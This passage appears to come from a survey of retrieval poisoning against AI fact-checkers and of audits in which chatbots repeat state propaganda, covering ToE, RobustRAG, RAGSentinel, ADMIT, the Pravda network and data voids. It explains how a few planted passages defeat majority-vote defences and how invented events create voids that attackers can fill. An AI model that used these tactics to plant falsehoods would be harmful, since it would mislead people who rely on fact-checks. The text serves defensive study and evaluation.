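*ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Tree of Evidence, a fact-checking agent that divides a claim into a tree of sub-claims when the evidence seems unreliable. A trained policy decides whether to stop or to search another source, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers, social media or fact-checking sites. Its reward comes mainly from searches that raise the system's reliability score, an estimate of how well the evidence supports the current verdict. The agent has a guarantee, but it doesn't cover the documents or the verdicts.

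The proof assumes that this score is always within ε of an ideal score. Over *T* searches, the total information the policy gains is within 4*T*ε of what the best policy would gain. This bound compares two ways of searching and sets no limit on the harm from false documents. A convincing planted page can wrongly raise the reliability score, and ε is then no longer small. The bound also quickly becomes too loose to be useful. With the system's maximum of five searches per claim and an ε of 0.05, the bound is 4 × 5 × 0.05 = 1, the full range of the score.

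In the ToE paper's own test of poisoned claims, ToE was right on 64 percent of them with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 54 percent with gpt-oss-20b, compared with 16 and 8 percent when the same models judged the claims without searching. But all the claims were false, so a checker that always answered "false" would have scored 100 percent. The claims also came from LIAR, a dataset of statements rated by PolitiFact, which is one of the sites ToE can search, so ToE may have found some of the published verdicts. In a separate test with 30 claims, removing Wikipedia and PolitiFact cut its accuracy from 80 to 57 percent.

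### Claims that need two documents

Answering from one passage at a time works only if a single passage can settle the claim. In the *DRNOISE* task about suppliers, a model that saw each genuine record alone should abstain, so the answer based on the planted review would win the vote 1 to 0.

Quan and colleagues compared RobustRAG with ordinary retrieval and their own method on three sets of questions, one of which, HotpotQA, requires facts from more than one document. The table shows the published results averaged over three small models and three kinds of attack, with one planted passage among ten.

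| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers without an attack** | | | |
| Ordinary retrieval | 73% | 73% | 82% |
| RobustRAG | 65% | 56% | 81% |
| RAGSentinel | 68% | 66% | 76% |
| **Attack success rate** | | | |
| Ordinary retrieval | 41% | 56% | 33% |
| RobustRAG | 12% | 28% | 7% |
| RAGSentinel | 5% | 8% | 6% |

RobustRAG lost the most accuracy on HotpotQA, where attacks on it also succeeded most often. One likely reason is that fewer genuine passages could answer those questions on their own, which left fewer votes against the planted one. RAGSentinel lets the model read its chosen passages together and lost less accuracy. The accuracy loss varies between studies. Tan and colleagues found that RobustRAG lost 11 points on HotpotQA with one model and none with another.

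Xiang and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to let the model read passages in small groups. In one of their tests, groups of three removed a seven-point loss of accuracy. But ten passages make only four such groups, so one planted passage leaves a vote of 3 to 1, and two in different groups produce a tie. Grouping therefore reduces the number of planted passages the vote can tolerate from four to one.

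The second remedy is to split the question into parts that can each be answered from a single passage, and vote on each part. Every part then needs its own majority of genuine passages, because an attacker can change the verdict by winning the vote on just one part that decides the claim. Fact2Fiction already targets individual sub-questions with its false documents.

Separate answers also take more computing time. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval in its original paper and five to seven times as long in tests by Quan and colleagues. With ten passages, it takes less than ten times as long because each run reads only one passage. RAGSentinel took about twice as long as ordinary retrieval, since it calls the main model only once. A checker that votes on five sub-questions would need this extra time for each one.

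### When most of the passages are wrong

RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel all need an honest majority, meaning that genuine passages outnumber planted ones. In practice, the genuine passages also have to address the claim. Xiang and colleagues argue that without that majority, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone.

They consider it unlikely that an attacker could take over most of the top results in a web search. In the ADMIT experiments, however, five planted passages regularly filled half of a top-10 list, so a vote could at best have ended in a tie. The certificates also treat each passage as a separate vote, even if one person wrote all five.

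The assumption is weakest on topics that few documents cover. Suppose only three of ten retrieved passages address a claim, and all three support it. Three planted passages that contradict the claim can tie the vote by displacing irrelevant passages, and two can win it 2 to 1 by displacing relevant ones. Retrieving more passages helps only if some of the extra ones address the claim.

The majority can also be honest but out of date. If six of ten guidelines give outdated advice on beta-blockers and four give the new advice, a majority vote selects the outdated advice, by the same rule that would select good advice if the other four passages were planted.

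## What audits of chatbots found on the open web

Auditors ask public chatbots about falsehoods that other people have already put online, then score the answers. A chatbot with web search works much like a document-based fact-checker, but these audits differ from the attack experiments described so far, in which researchers planted the false documents themselves. Most of the audits concern Russian propaganda, and several concern a group of websites called the Pravda network.

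### The Pravda network

The Pravda network (*pravda* is Russian for "truth") republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produces no original content. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it began in April 2022, and by March 2025 it had 150 sites aimed at 49 countries and had published more than 3.6 million articles in the previous year. In *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

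In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The network's pages could influence a chatbot by entering its training data or by turning up when it searches the web.

Some evidence suggests that Russian propagandists want to influence what AI systems say. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked documents with a plan to shape what AI systems will "know" about the war in Ukraine. Neither Dougan's remark nor the leaked documents show that such efforts work.

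For training data, the best evidence comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab couldn't test the effect of these articles because it used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model whose training data ends in December 2023, so it tested older propaganda instead. Given the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. But it couldn't reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the operation's pages. A model may therefore never memorize a page that is in the archive, and a model that can recite a false article won't necessarily endorse it when someone asks a question.

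### Seeding or missing coverage?

The main evidence that seeding already works is an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* breaks the answers down as 33.5 percent repeated, 48.2 percent debunked and 18.2 percent inconclusive. The website Riddle adds that 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to Pravda sites, so chatbots were retrieving the pages.

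Counting direct links may also understate the network's reach. DFRLab and CheckFirst found Pravda pages cited on Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). A chatbot that reads one of those Wikipedia articles or notes can pick up a Pravda story without linking to Pravda.

The rival explanation is that chatbots cite such sites mostly in data voids, where there are few reliable pages to cite. Researchers first used the idea for search engines, and Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) applied it to chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 the same 13 questions, repeating each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site.

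The links were concentrated on obscure questions. The table gives the count for each type, with totals calculated from the study's design.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | With a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known narrative | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | Whether Zelensky banned Truth Social | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Detail found only in pro-Kremlin stories | Whether the Pentagon runs 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (13%) |

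Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all three types. That doesn't quite follow for grooming through search, because planted pages do best where few genuine pages compete with them. Deliberate seeding and accidental data voids would both produce the pattern in the table.

Knowing whether the network deliberately targets gaps in coverage would distinguish the two explanations. Alyukov and colleagues point out that it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, which doesn't look like careful targeting. Bulk publishing could still succeed by chance, since some of several million articles are bound to cover subjects nobody else has written about.

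Pravda links also explain few of the false answers in this study. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 and never linked to the network. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The remaining falsehoods must have come from other pages, the models' memory or invention, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out invention.

### How questions and scoring change the result

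The two studies differ more on false claims than on links. Pravda links appeared in 12 percent of answers in NewsGuard's audit and in 9 percent when Alyukov and colleagues put five of its questions to a different set of chatbots. False claims appeared in 33 percent of answers in NewsGuard's audit and in 5 percent in the study by Alyukov and colleagues.

Some of that gap comes from the choice of questions. If Alyukov and colleagues had asked only about well-known narratives, they would have reported no Pravda links at all, and if they had asked only about obscure details, 13 percent. In general, when a share *w* of an audit's questions falls in data voids, the measured failure rate is

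$$F=w\,F_{\text{void}}+(1-w)\,F_{\text{covered}}$$

and the auditor chooses *w*. Nobody outside the companies knows its value for the questions people really ask.

Audit results also depend on scoring. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a "yes" or "no" before the explanation, which pushes a chatbot to judge the claim, and they counted an answer as false only if it confirmed the claim. They object that NewsGuard published neither its full set of questions nor its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and grouped answers that repeated a falsehood with answers that flagged it. NewsGuard does score debunking as a separate category, so the last complaint must be about how it classified individual answers, which outsiders can't check without seeing them.

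NewsGuard (2025) reported in September that the rate at which ten chatbots spread false claims about the news had risen from 18 to 35 percent in a year. Over the same period, the chatbots stopped refusing to answer.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

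The last two rows, calculated from NewsGuard's totals, make the change look less alarming. Chatbots debunked more claims than before, and the error rate among the answers they gave rose by about a third rather than doubling. Web search became more common in chatbots during these months and gave them access to information about recent events. This probably explains why they stopped declining to answer, though the totals can't show how much of the change it caused. If the new answers are often wrong, they are worse for a fact-checker than no answer.

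The same issue affects *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a NewsGuard comparison of seven Chinese chatbots with ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, against 24 percent for the Western ones. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Declining to answer leaves a user uninformed, but it isn't the same failure as repeating the falsehood.

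### How a data void can be exploited

Data voids can arise without an attacker, but an attacker can also look for one or create one. The easiest way to create one is to report something that never happened. Reliable outlets don't normally cover events that didn't occur, so for a while they publish nothing that contradicts the invented story.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers that concerned contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent.

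One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. In one answer, Mistral said yes and cited the Russian Ministry of Defence. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and said it had found only Russian state media reports, with no independent confirmation. Both answers count towards the 70 percent that repeated a claim, although a careful journalist might have written much the same as Claude. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48 percent, or about 20 and 34 percent of all the answers in question.

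Mistral was also inconsistent. Over eight attempts at the Volnoye question, its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. A single run of an audit or fact-checker may therefore not predict the system's next answer.

A chatbot can find very little on a topic that newspaper subscribers can read about in detail. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, notes that leading newspapers in democratic countries usually sit behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read.

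A void can also arise when the only evidence is in another language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only debunking was in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunking and summarised it for him, but a checker that searched only in English would have missed it.

A good fact-check supplies reliable information where there was none, but chatbots' answers don't always reflect it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after it had written about them.

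### NPR's comparison with search engines

Most audits report how often chatbots fail without comparing that to how users would have fared without a chatbot. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard made that comparison in the summer of 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* covers 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, all less than eight months old. The test used two questions for each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

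The researchers put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. An answer counted as a debunking only if it rejected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the question about the monastery.

Meta AI gave one inadequate answer about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

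When NPR compared chatbots with Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, it counted only complete failures to challenge the story. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The test was lenient towards search engines, because one sound link was enough to pass and a real user might not have clicked on it.

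The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. They still debunked most of the stories overall, but they failed to challenge a falsehood more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15.

NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. This fits the data-void explanation, as does a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

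### Demos and the Foundation to Battle Injustice

The British think tank Demos focused on a single organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. In the Demos report *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine turned 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles into questions in English, German and French. One narrative was that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products.

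Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reports results for five models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. In 16.6 percent of the answers, the model endorsed the foundation's story, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without revealing that a sanctioned source was behind it, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claim in some way. The failure rate is therefore about 17 percent, or 48 percent if missing context counts as a failure.

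Demos goes further than the other auditors in arguing that the operation designed its pages for AI systems. Miller (2026) writes in *AI Manipulation* that the 3,000 answers cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, on sites that made one source look like many. A verifier could mistake these copies for independent confirmation. Miller also reports that 98 percent of the pages examined gave AI crawlers free access to their text. This is weaker evidence, because websites allow crawlers by default.

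The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots play along with leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six, but objects to Demos concluding from this that Russia rigged its websites for AI. The criticism is fair as far as the percentages go, because they show only that models used the material. A page can be easy for a machine to read unintentionally, and generative engine optimisation uses the same features for ordinary marketing.

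### A much larger audit

The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026), describes a system that automatically writes questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine. Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. On questions about narratives the Kremlin was promoting, fewer than 10 percent of the answers agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it.

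No model was best on every measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it. A ranking based on one measure would therefore mislead anyone choosing a model for fact-checking.

Greene and Shapiro say that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale, but the selection of questions is probably a better explanation. A small sample makes an estimate less certain but doesn't push it upwards, and Alyukov and colleagues got a low rate from only 13 questions. In the abstract of *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro also criticise earlier audits for being opaque about how they constructed their questions. Drawing thousands of questions from a documented pool avoids that problem.

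Greene and Shapiro's result is compatible with GDI's 70 percent. GDI sought out topics with almost no reliable coverage and counted any repetition of a claim, even with a warning attached. Greene and Shapiro sampled propaganda more broadly and counted only agreement. Most questions appear to be fairly safe, but a small share, of unknown size, are not.

The wording of a question may matter too. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a benchmark, released by the Institute of the Estonian Language in June 2026, that asks 75 questions in neutral, biased and manipulative versions. Claude models came first among the 60 tested, and Mistral's newest model was in the bottom third. A Claude model scored the answers, which could have biased the results towards Claude models, though disinformation experts had checked its scoring.

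Some audits measure whether chatbots give access to a source's material, not whether they accept its claims. In September 2026 The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* reported an investigation by Reporters Without Borders, which found that most chatbots give users access to material from state outlets banned in the EU. That may be a legal problem for the companies, but a chatbot can quote RT accurately and still reject what it says.

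### What the companies say

Google told NPR that it disagreed with the methodology because many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links. It also said the questions were rare and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. Greene and Shapiro found a lower rate for ordinary questions, which gives some support to the point about normal use. But people are most likely to consult a fact-checker about strange claims that are circulating, so the rarity of the questions is a weaker defence when chatbots are used for fact-checking. The companies could settle the matter by publishing how often users ask such questions, as Alyukov and colleagues suggest.

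OpenAI objected that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a retired model available only through its developer interface, not in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model Demos used, Mistral Small 3.2, from its finished product, which adds reasoning and context scanning. Gemini 2.5 Flash was not Google's newest model either. The Demos figures are therefore weak evidence of what someone using a current chatbot app would see. They are more relevant to automated fact-checkers, whose developers usually access models through these interfaces and have to add their own safeguards.

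Companies also fix the failures that auditors show them. The queries that NPR passed to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. These fixes help users, but a chatbot will score better on a repeat audit with the same questions even if the underlying weakness remains.

### Why field rates are lower than laboratory rates

An audit that finds 5 or 17 percent doesn't contradict the experiments in which planted passages reversed half of the verdicts or more, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Suppose a chatbot retrieves a propaganda page for a share *r* of the questions, repeats the falsehood in a share *a* of those cases, and repeats it in a share *b* of the others for some other reason. An audit reports the total:

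$$R=r\,a+(1-r)\,b$$

The study by Alyukov and colleagues gives a rough estimate of each part, if one treats a cited page as a retrieved page and assumes that the 21 false answers include the four that used Pravda links to support a falsehood. Then *r* is 34/416 (8 percent), *a* is 4/34 (12 percent) and *b* is 17/382 (4 percent), which together give the reported 5 percent.

ADMIT and similar experiments plant passages that the retriever is nearly certain to return, which makes *r* almost 1. They also choose claims that a model first judged correctly, which keeps *b* low. Their attack success rate is therefore close to *a*, so ADMIT's 46 percent with one planted passage should be compared with the 12 percent rather than the 5 percent.

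Even that comparison is loose. It rests on 34 answers, 28 of them from Copilot, and a citation is an imperfect sign of what a chatbot read. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched the web without citing anything. Each ADMIT passage was also written for one claim and explained away the evidence against it, whereas the Pravda network republishes stories written for other purposes. A low rate for Pravda shows that a crude method seldom works on popular chatbots, but not how often a careful page written for one claim in a data void would work.

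Nearly all the questions in these audits concern false claims, so a chatbot that rejected every claim would get a perfect score. Laboratory benchmarks usually include true claims as well, so they can detect a verifier that rejects too many of them.

Audits also rarely include a control, so they can't show how many false answers the propaganda sites caused. GDI came closest by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Across 34 matched answers, the number whose search results included those sites fell from 30 to 1 with the list. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions, at 10 and 13. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but it suggests that blocking known propaganda sites doesn't by itself give a chatbot better sources.
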